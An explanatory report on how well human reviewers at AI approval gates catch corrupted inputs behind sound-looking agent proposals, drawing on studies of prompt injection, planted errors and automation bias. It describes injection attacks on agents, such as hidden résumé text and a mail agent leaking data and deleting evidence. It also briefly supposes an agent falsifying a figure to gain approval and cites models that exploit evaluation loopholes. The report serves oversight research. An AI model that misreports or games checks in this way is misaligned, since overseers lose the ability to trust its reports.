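# Can Human Reviewers Detect Corrupted Premises Behind a Well-Argued AI Proposal?

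## What a corrupted premise is and why good reasoning does not reveal it

An approval gate is a point at which an AI system must wait for a person to accept or reject what it proposes. Developers build such gates into AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, read files, send messages and operate other software on someone's behalf. The person receives a proposal, which is a recommendation or planned action with the reasons for it. Those reasons rest on premises, which are statements of fact that the proposal relies on but does not prove. A premise is corrupted if it is false or misleading because somebody altered, planted or selectively withheld an input. A reviewer can follow every step of the reasoning, find each one correct, and still approve a bad decision because one premise is corrupted.

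### What happens at the gate

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review cycle in which the system pauses an action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and then resumes accordingly. The developer can set the checkpoints in advance, or the agent can request a review when it is uncertain.

Approving every step would wear people out, so designers usually filter actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides whatever remains. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows this pattern with five permission levels, ranging from a prompt for every dangerous action to no gates. *When a Permitted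 Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens outside software development, with cases from email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the approval screen show a plain-language summary of the action, a coloured mark for how hard it is to undo, buttons to approve, reject or modify, and an expandable panel with earlier steps and the agent's reasoning. That reasoning is the rationale, the explanation an AI system gives for its own answer or proposal. Real prompts often give the reviewer less. Of the 290 user reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.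 Other systems show a full trace of reasoning and actions. In the experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but impactful errors in a verbose display of this kind.

Even a perfect trace can show the reviewer everything the agent did without showing whether what the agent read was true.

### A purchase of 200 pumps

Suppose an agent proposes that a hospital buy 200 pumps from a new supplier. The new pump costs $1,800 and the current one $2,000. Each failure costs the hospital $10,000, and the comparison covers five years. The current pump fails at a rate of 1% a year. The agent has found a yearly failure rate of 0.4% for the new pump in a file that the new supplier controls, but the true rate is 4%.

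The agent computes the cost of one pump as its price plus 5 × (yearly failure rate) × $10,000:

| | Price | Yearly failure rate | Cost of failures over five years | Five-year cost per pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pump | $2,000 | 1% | $500 | $2,500 |
| New pump, as proposed | $1,800 | 0.4% | $200 | $2,000 |
| New pump, in fact | $1,800 | 4% | $2,000 | $3,800 |

Every step of the proposal's arithmetic is right, and on its figures the hospital saves $500 a pump, or $100,000 on the whole order. In fact the hospital loses $1,300 a pump, or $260,000 on the order.

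The decision depends on the new pump's failure rate. With the other figures held fixed, the two pumps cost the same when the new one fails at 1.4% a year, and any higher rate makes the purchase a loss. The hospital should expect about forty failures across all 200 pumps in five years, rather than the roughly four that the proposal implies.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

The distinction between valid and sound arguments describes what went wrong here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid because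 the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unsound because both premises are false.

The pump proposal has the same structure with nothing absurd in it to warn the reader. Its premises are:

1. The new pump costs $1,800 and fails at 0.4% a year.
2. The current pump costs $2,000 and fails at 1% a year.
3. Each failure costs $10,000, and the hospital will use either pump for five years.
4. The hospital should buy whichever pump costs less over that time.

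If all four premises are true, the hospital should buy the new pump. The argument is valid but unsound, because the failure rate in the first premise is false.

Checking the steps tests only validity. On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends entirely on an argument's form, which is what remains when placeholders replace its particular content. If *r* stands for the new pump's failure rate, the cost is $1,800 + $50,000 × *r*. A reviewer who checks the working confirms that the agent multiplied correctly and then compared the result with $2,500. The working is equally correct at *r* = 0.004, where the new pump is cheaper, and at *r* = 0.04, where it is much more expensive. To find out which value is true, the reviewer has to look outside the proposal, for example at the maintenance records of a hospital that already uses the pump.

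Careful reading still helps. Few real proposals are purely deductive, and a reviewer can question a forecast that applies a past failure rate to the next five years by asking how many pumps the supplier observed and for how long. A careless falsification may also contradict itself, giving a failure rate of 0.4% on one page and a count of failures on another that implies a rate ten times as high. But a consistent falsification contains no contradiction to find, and a confident answer to the reviewer's question may come from the same file as the false figure.

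An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. If the new pump's real rate were 1.2%, its five-year cost would be $2,400, and the hospital would still save $20,000 by buying it even though the supplier's file was false. So a reviewer who finds a corrupted premise has a good reason to stop the proposal, because it no longer supports its conclusion. The hospital would still have to work out afresh whether the purchase is a bad one.

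### Three faults that can produce the same wrong number

A false 0.4% can reach the reviewer's screen in three ways. First, the agent may misread a file that gives the correct rate of 4%. Strong systems still make honest mistakes like this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long workflows.

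Alternatively, the agent may read 4% and write 0.4% to win approval, in which case it is misleading the reviewer on purpose. Bengio and colleagues also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. That falls short of lying to a reviewer about a pump, but it shows that systems can pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure.

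Or the supplier falsified the file to show 0.4%, and the agent reports that figure faithfully. Only this case, in which an honest AI relies on corrupt input, involves a corrupted premise in the strict sense.

The distinction matters because these cases call for different checks. A reviewer who compares the proposal with the supplier's file will catch both the misreading and the lie. If the supplier falsified the file, the proposal will match it, and the reviewer will become more confident in the false number. Tests of the AI's honesty will also miss a falsified file, because the agent isn't lying. A more capable agent will make fewer reading and arithmetic mistakes, but it helps against a falsified file only if it looks for a second source and gives that source proper weight.

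Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, study a broader class of attacks that they call agent-mediated deception, in which "an agent correctly executes a corrupted mission". In one example, a hidden note in an applicant's résumé shifts a recruitment agent's advice. In another, a malicious email makes a mail agent steal the user's data. The mail example goes beyond corrupted premises because the attacker changes the agent's task as well as its facts, but their explanation of why people are vulnerable also applies to corrupted premises. They argue that people are on guard when they receive an unsolicited email, but after delegating work to an agent they mostly ask whether the work is done. Very few of the 303 participants noticed anything wrong.

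### Where the corruption can enter

Users assume that an agent perceives the outside world accurately, that its memory is intact, and that its tools do what they should. Li and colleagues sort the points of entry by these three assumptions. Five of their nine test scenarios attack perception, three attack memory, and one attacks the tools. They chose this split because attacks on perception are the most common today.

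Perception covers the documents and web pages the agent reads, including the supplier's file. The agent needs outside material to do its job, and much of it comes from parties with an interest in the outcome.

Stored memory is less visible. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a false note that the new pump did well in an earlier trial could enter the proposal months later with no document attached. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace the evidence behind an agent's output, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a false memory item can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

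Tool results are the answers an agent gets from other software, such as the results of a database query or a price lookup. If the agent had asked a maintenance database for the failure rate, a tampered reply would have done the same damage as the falsified file. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a corrupted premise can look like a finding from another agent.

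A premise can also be corrupted by omission, without any false statement. The supplier's file might give a true failure rate of 0.4% for pumps in their first year of service and leave out the later years, when most of the failures happen. This is probably the hardest kind of corruption for a reviewer to catch, because a fact-check of every sentence would find no errors and the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

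A citation helps less with any of these than one might hope. Wang and colleagues point out that research on attribution, which links an AI's claims to supporting sources, usually takes each source as given. A link beside the 0.4% gives the reviewer its provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it on the way. The reviewer still has to judge whether the supplier's file is reliable. Whether software can usefully track untrusted data through an agent's work is a separate question.

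### Measuring whether reviewers notice

Two numbers describe how well a gate performs. The catch rate is the share of corrupted proposals that reviewers reject or flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that they reject or flag. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects every proposal scores 100% on both.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 20 of the 80 participants used a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45%, and 110 of 120 legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of about 8%. The unsafe requests broke a rule that the user had set, such as sending an auditor a file built from raw invoice rows after the user had allowed only summary totals. No premise was false, so these figures do not predict how well reviewers would do on the pump purchase.

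False alarms matter when corruption is rare. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is corrupted and reviewers perform at those same rates. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would reject four or five of the ten corrupted ones and about 82 sound ones. Roughly one rejection in nineteen would be justified, and staff who see that record may well begin to approve proposals with little scrutiny. In ordinary operation nobody knows which proposals are corrupted, so measuring these rates requires planted errors, which are known faults added to see whether reviewers catch them.

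Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A hospital manager who approves a proposal unread shows automation bias, but not overreliance if the proposal happens to be good. A manager who redoes the pump arithmetic, finds the 0.4% figure in the supplier's file and approves a flawed proposal has over-relied despite checking a good deal. Telling reviewers to be more diligent would help the first manager more than the second.

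### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, in areas that include parts of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

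The article sets no minimum catch rate, and its list of what overseers must be able to do doesn't mention whether the system's inputs are true. The nearest requirement concerns anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, but an agent that computes correctly from a falsified file may show none of these. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

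As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), reports that the bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that recommends which pumps to buy probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the hospital would have to decide for itself what its approval gate must catch.

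## How often reviewers notice corrupted inputs without special help

A hospital setting its own standard for an approval gate needs to know how well reviewers do without training or redesigned screens. The closest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who had 303 people work with AI agents whose inputs, memory or tools the researchers had compromised. Participants who saw only a general warning at the start noticed something odd in 8.6% of their tasks and correctly explained the problem in 2.7%.

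### How the experiment worked

Li and colleagues recruited 329 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped 26 who had rushed, ignored the instructions or given nonsensical answers. The remaining 303 were well educated and used to AI: 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or technical jobs, and 51% used language models every day.

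Each participant completed three of the nine tasks in a role such as a project manager choosing the best candidate. A short tutorial encouraged them to focus on the task so that they would not guess the study's purpose. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was old by 2026. Its age matters little here because the researchers wanted the attacks to succeed so they could measure how people responded. The attacks succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs.

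Six of the nine tasks came close to a corrupted premise as defined here:

- Hidden text in a résumé inflated a candidate's qualifications.
- A hidden instruction in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- A comment inside a job applicant's code misled the agent about the code's quality.
- A malicious web page made the agent switch off its search tool and invent citations.
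- A planted developer guide led the agent to recommend a malicious software package.
- A doctored tool description made the agent add $10 to the fare of a competing taxi service.

The other three did different kinds of harm: a cover letter contained an odd spelling, a booking agent told an airline about a user's heart surgery, and a mail agent sent private data to an attacker and deleted the evidence.

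Afterwards the researchers asked a neutral question: "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" They counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the risk. Those people then described what had seemed wrong, and the researchers counted the risk as accurately identified only if the description matched the attack. For example, thinking the taxi fares looked strange counted as perceiving a risk, but accurate identification meant writing that the agent had inflated the competitor's price.

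### Results by type of warning

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start of the experiment. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside every response. The interactive alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

| Warning | Participants | Tasks completed | Tasks in which they noticed something |
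|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Interactive alert | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

The task counts in this table are reconstructed. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of users, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure, while 47 tasks out of 549 does. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack, although nearly all participants faced three.

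Correct identification was much rarer, at 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the interactive alert. (One passage of the study labels these two figures as rates of perception, but its conclusion gives 2.7% as the share who correctly identified the deception, which fits the other numbers.)

Every group in the study received some warning, so the group shown a static notice is the closest match to reviewers without special help. Only 24% of that group remembered seeing the notice.

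The 8.6% figure is a generous estimate of how often such a reviewer would stop a bad proposal. "Unsure" counted as noticing. The question also prompted people to think of something odd, which an approval screen usually doesn't do. In the sample questionnaire, the next questions reveal the manipulation and ask how serious it was, so people who answered task by task would have known about one deception before answering about the next. Most importantly, Li and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they rejected, and some people who feel a vague doubt will approve anyway.

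Li and colleagues also report inconsistent group sizes for the comparison between warnings. They write that they randomly assigned participants to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit only the second set. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce such a split, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The increase from 8.6% to 20% or 25% is too large to attribute to chance. Chance could explain the gap between the reminder and the alert, because a difference of at least five points would occur about a quarter of the time if the two worked equally well.

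### No sound output to compare with

All nine tasks contained an attack. Nobody reviewed the work of an uncompromised agent, so the study cannot give a false alarm rate.

This matters most for the alert, because a dialog box that announces suspicious output may help people see the fault or may only make them more willing to answer "unsure". If the same box had appeared over honest output and 20% of people had reported something odd, the 25% would be weak evidence of detection. The identification rates are somewhat better evidence, because people can't work out that a hidden instruction raised a taxi fare from general suspicion alone. Those rates rose from 2.7% to 17.2%, which suggests that the interruption helped some people find the actual fault, unless the wording of the alert gave it away.

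The alert was also tested under easier conditions than those of actual review, because it interrupted people only when there was a real attack. In practice, software that looks for corrupted inputs will miss some of them and will also interrupt people over sound proposals.

### Faults that are easy to check and faults that are not

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with interactive alert |
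|---|---|---|
| Web search with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter with an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Taxi comparison with an inflated fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Mail agent that leaked private data | 9.3% | 15% |

Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people and 50% is ten, which makes the exact figures imprecise. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the pattern to the effort that verification takes. An interrupted participant could reread the cover letter and see "Universität" where "University" should have been. Checking a fare or the authenticity of an email takes more work, and people who were already busy tended to guess.

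Buying 200 pumps resembles the taxi task because a hospital manager interrupted by an alert still has to find out how often the new pump fails.

High stakes did not make people more observant either. Participants rated the depression questionnaire as the most serious of the nine tasks, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. They gave those ratings after learning about the manipulation, so the ratings reflect how they saw the danger in hindsight, not necessarily while working.

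### Missed warnings and rising trust

Participants who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often trusted AI agents more afterward. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as proof that somebody was looking after security, and so as a reason to worry less.

A reviewer at an approval gate who fails to act on a warning may scrutinize the next proposal less than if there had been no warning. Li and colleagues measured trust only once, after the tasks, so they could not test whether participants who failed to act on a warning went on to miss more errors.

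The alert group rated the experience as the most pleasant, and Li and colleagues infer that users value a well-designed interruption. But the high score, 4.59 out of 5, came from the people in that group who had missed the attack. Those who noticed it gave 3.96, close to the 3.86 and 3.87 from people who noticed attacks in the other two groups. False reassurance explains these ratings at least as well as appreciation of a useful safeguard does.

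### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues report that, with the static notice, participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. They call this an "Expert's Paradox" and attribute it to experts examining the quality of the agent's output while assuming it was produced honestly.

The numbers are too small to show that professionals notice corrupted inputs less often than other participants. The 69 professionals detected the corruption in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), and the 114 other participants detected it in 33 of 342 (9.6%). If the two groups were equally good at noticing, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 24% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.5 percentage points worse for the professionals to 1.7 points better. The professionals also did slightly worse with the reminder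 (18.4% against 21.5%) and with the alert (22.2% against 26.5%), but combining the results from all three conditions only lowers the probability to about 17%. These calculations treat each person's three answers as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The comparison between professionals and non-professionals may not be fair. Li and colleagues steered the block with the two coding tasks and the medical one towards people with relevant backgrounds, so the professionals probably faced a different mix of tasks. The gaps within the coding tasks look large, but they rest on small numbers. None of the professionals noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the non-professionals did. Only about 60 people attempted each task with the static notice, so that 8.1% is a handful of people.

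A related result has better support. Participants with a master's degree or a doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0028). But a degree is not the same as expertise in the matter under review. All the experts in the study were technical, and Li and colleagues leave open whether specialists in medicine or finance would behave similarly. These data give the hospital no good reason to keep its pump engineer away from the gate, but they do suggest that it shouldn't count on technical skill alone to expose a false input.

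### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking from participants' comments. In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for anything else. In partial verification, they check the first few things the agent did and trust the rest. In utility override, they accept a risk because the agent is so useful. People with a transparency preference treat a security warning as a sign of a good system. In algorithmic adherence, people assume that an agent which performs well must also be safe, and in vigilance degradation, they gradually become less careful after a run of good experiences.

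Checking only some of the inputs would be especially harmful in the pump case. A manager who looks up the new pump's price and confirms that it is $1,800 has learned nothing about the failure rate, but may well feel more confident in that figure too.

Li and colleagues believe that the six patterns reinforce one another because people who find the AI useful check it less and eventually defer to it completely. That is reasonable, but the patterns are best treated as hypotheses. The participants spent less than half an hour on their tasks, which is too short a time to show whether this habit forms over weeks of real work, and people's accounts of why they missed something are not always right.

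The study's evidence on who notices more attacks is also mixed. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24.3% of attacks, against 6.9% for the rest, and there was a similar gap between those who trusted the agent little during the task and those who trusted it more. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so noticing an attack, such as an invented citation, may have caused the distrust.

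Attitudes recorded beforehand predicted little about who would notice an attack. In the main analysis, participants who were confident that they could spot AI errors noticed 8.0% of attacks, and less confident ones noticed 8.9%. Participants who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than the others. Initial trust also made no difference in that analysis, although in a separate comparison the people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). An organisation would therefore learn almost nothing about who will notice attacks by asking potential reviewers how careful they are.

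### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

The low rates might simply reflect hurried people on a paid website. Medical journal reviewers are a useful comparison because they are specialists whose job is to find faults, and researchers have tested them with planted errors.

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, with a range of zero to five according to a conference version in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*. Knowing who had written the paper or having to sign their reports did not affect how many weaknesses reviewers noticed. A group that did not know it was in a study performed no differently, which suggests that low effort by reviewers who felt unobserved was not the main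 reason they missed so many.

A larger experiment produced similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time.

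Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. The errors reviewers were least likely to catch included those about the study's context. That is discouraging for approval gates, because a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to notice such errors.

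Counts of missed errors may overstate how often reviewers fail, because a reviewer can stop looking after finding enough to reject a paper. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a scientist who had unknowingly reviewed a paper with eight planted errors. The scientist had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. The researchers would score that review three out of eight, although it was adequate for deciding whether to publish the paper.

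More generally, the 30% is hard to apply to an approval gate because a paper with nine major errors gives its reviewer nine chances to object, while a proposal with a single corrupted premise gives only one. If each error had an independent 29% chance of discovery, about 95% of reviewers would find at least one of the nine, but 71% would miss the single premise. In reality, the errors were not found independently. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, where independent chances would produce about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much more thorough than others, so detection depends on who gets the manuscript to a degree that the average doesn't show.

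### What training added

Schroter and her co-workers had randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package, or a control group that got neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes reform in scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after the training. Six months later the advantage was no longer apparent.

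Other trials of ways to improve peer review have found little benefit. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* reports that written feedback and structured workshops at another journal did not improve reviews, although attendees liked the workshops. Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work.

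Li and colleagues propose simulated attacks as a form of training. More than 90% of their participants who noticed an attack under a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future, and being deceived may well teach people more than a workshop does. But an intention stated the same afternoon is weak evidence of lasting change, given that the measured improvement in the *BMJ* trial had faded within six months.

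Training also made the *BMJ* reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper was badly flawed, so rejection was always sensible, and the trial could not show whether the reviewers had become better at telling flawed papers from sound ones or just harsher. Where most proposals are sound, the training would be worthwhile only if it had made reviewers better at telling the two apart.

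### When reviewers already know the facts

People do much better when they can compare a draft with something they know. The 2026 review *For the record*, which covers software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors arose in ordinary transcription and were not planted, and a clinician who was in the room can often tell that a note gives the wrong drug or dose.

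A very small test of AI-drafted notes in an emergency department supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each worked from that draft, and five removed the false entry, while the least experienced left it in. Five out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the result concerns a single error that the researchers had not planted. It shows that people can catch a false statement of fact in fluent AI text, but physicians normally have the patient's chart to check against, and a splint is easy to look up.

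Omissions are harder to notice than visible mistakes, even for people who know the facts. *For the record* attributes this to the need to recognise what is absent rather than react to what is there. The emergency department audit found six omissions in the same 50 drafts, but most were probably harmless, because the physicians left out the same item 58% of the time when they wrote notes by hand for those cases. Neither source tested omissions chosen for their effect, such as a supplier withholding the later years of a pump's failure record.

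AI reviewers also miss planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system may have reached its score partly by raising many objections.

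The manager who reviews the pump purchase has less to work with than any of these reviewers. The journal reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors even though the evidence was in the manuscript, and the physicians could compare the draft with a patient they had treated. The manager has no experience with the new pump to check the false failure rate against. The detection rate of about 8% in the taxi task is therefore a better guide than the 30% from the journals. Even 8% could be too high, since some of the participants it counts had only said that they were unsure.

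## Automation bias and how to organise the reviewer's work

When reviewers overlook a false failure rate, it is often because checking takes effort, most proposals are sound, and each proposal that turns out well makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Automation bias grows under these conditions, even among conscientious people. The designer of an approval gate controls some of these conditions, such as how many proposals a reviewer handles and what the reviewer has to do before approving one.

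### Why checking comes to look pointless

Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is corrupted, *d* the chance that a check would expose the corruption, *L* the loss that the hospital would then avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Approving the pump purchase would lose the hospital $260,000. Suppose that asking another hospital for its maintenance records costs $500 in staff time and has an even chance of exposing the false failure rate. The check is then worth its cost if the manager thinks the chance of corruption is more than about one in 260.

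A good record lowers the manager's estimate below that threshold. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the chance that the next proposal is corrupted at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* faultless ones. After 20 faultless proposals of this size, the manager would put that chance at 4.5%, which makes the check worth about $5,900. After 260, the check is worth slightly less than the $500 it costs, so a manager who reasons this way stops checking.

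The agent's record may be wrong. A purchase counts as a success until somebody discovers that the pumps are failing, which can take years, and a manager who no longer checks will find no faults. Someone who wants to plant a false figure can also wait until people trust the agent. The reviewer may stop checking well before the hospital would want, because checking takes the reviewer's time but the hospital bears the loss from a missed error.

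Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested parts of this account in an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites in its discussion of automation bias. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

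The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the right one, while others only had to click. For each participant, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

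As expected, people who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than people who only clicked, though the effect was weak. They also raised fewer false objections, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66%).

Participants who first saw three correct figures from the AI did about as well on the later tables as those who first saw three wrong ones. Three examples may be too few to affect trust, since people who work with an agent form their opinion of it over weeks. The bonus did not help, but it was small and most participants could expect to miss it.

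### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they examine every case. Researchers who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task modelled on baggage screening, in which observers looked for tools among overlapping objects. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

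Observers who rarely find a target give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more of the targets that do appear. They also miss some by answering too hastily. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when observers could correct their last answer, although later experiments with harder images still found it. Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test cases added to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when half of the cases showed cancer.

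Applying this to approval gates is an extrapolation, because a screener who looks long enough can see a tool in a suitcase, but a reviewer can't tell a false failure rate from a true one just by looking at it. Still, there is reason to suspect that experiments with many faults overstate how well reviewers do. Hossain and colleagues measured a 45% catch rate with a conventional prompt in a test where half of the requests were unsafe. Reviewers would probably do worse at a gate where one proposal in a hundred is corrupted.

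### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Some reviewers approve a proposal without reading it. Others read it, have some doubts about a figure, and accept it anyway because the agent has presumably read more than any person could. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who observed both patterns in research on automation. Automated cues seemed to make people search less for other information and think less carefully about the information they had.

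A lighter workload may help a manager who doesn't check the agent's proposal, but it does less for one who checks it and then defers to the agent. That manager needs a basis for disagreeing that doesn't come from the agent.

The clearest recent evidence that people approve AI actions without checking them comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are safe and deserve approval.

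A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these prompts, so a low human score supported its case. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic does not report their false alarm rate. But the danger was visible in the text of the prompt, whereas a false failure rate would not be visibly false, which suggests that reviewers would do even worse at detecting corrupted premises.

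*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone. Then they saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and either kept or changed their own.

Overall, the AI raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. However, in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI's answer was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer.

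Most of those reversals came from physicians who thought the sources supported the AI. Physicians who thought at least one source supported its wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. These were the physicians' own ratings, so the cause could run the other way, since someone already inclined to believe the AI may read its sources generously. Either way, looking at the sources did not protect physicians when the sources seemed to support the error.

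### How far experience protects people

Experience helps, but how much it helps varies greatly between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

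| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. All of them had seen the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

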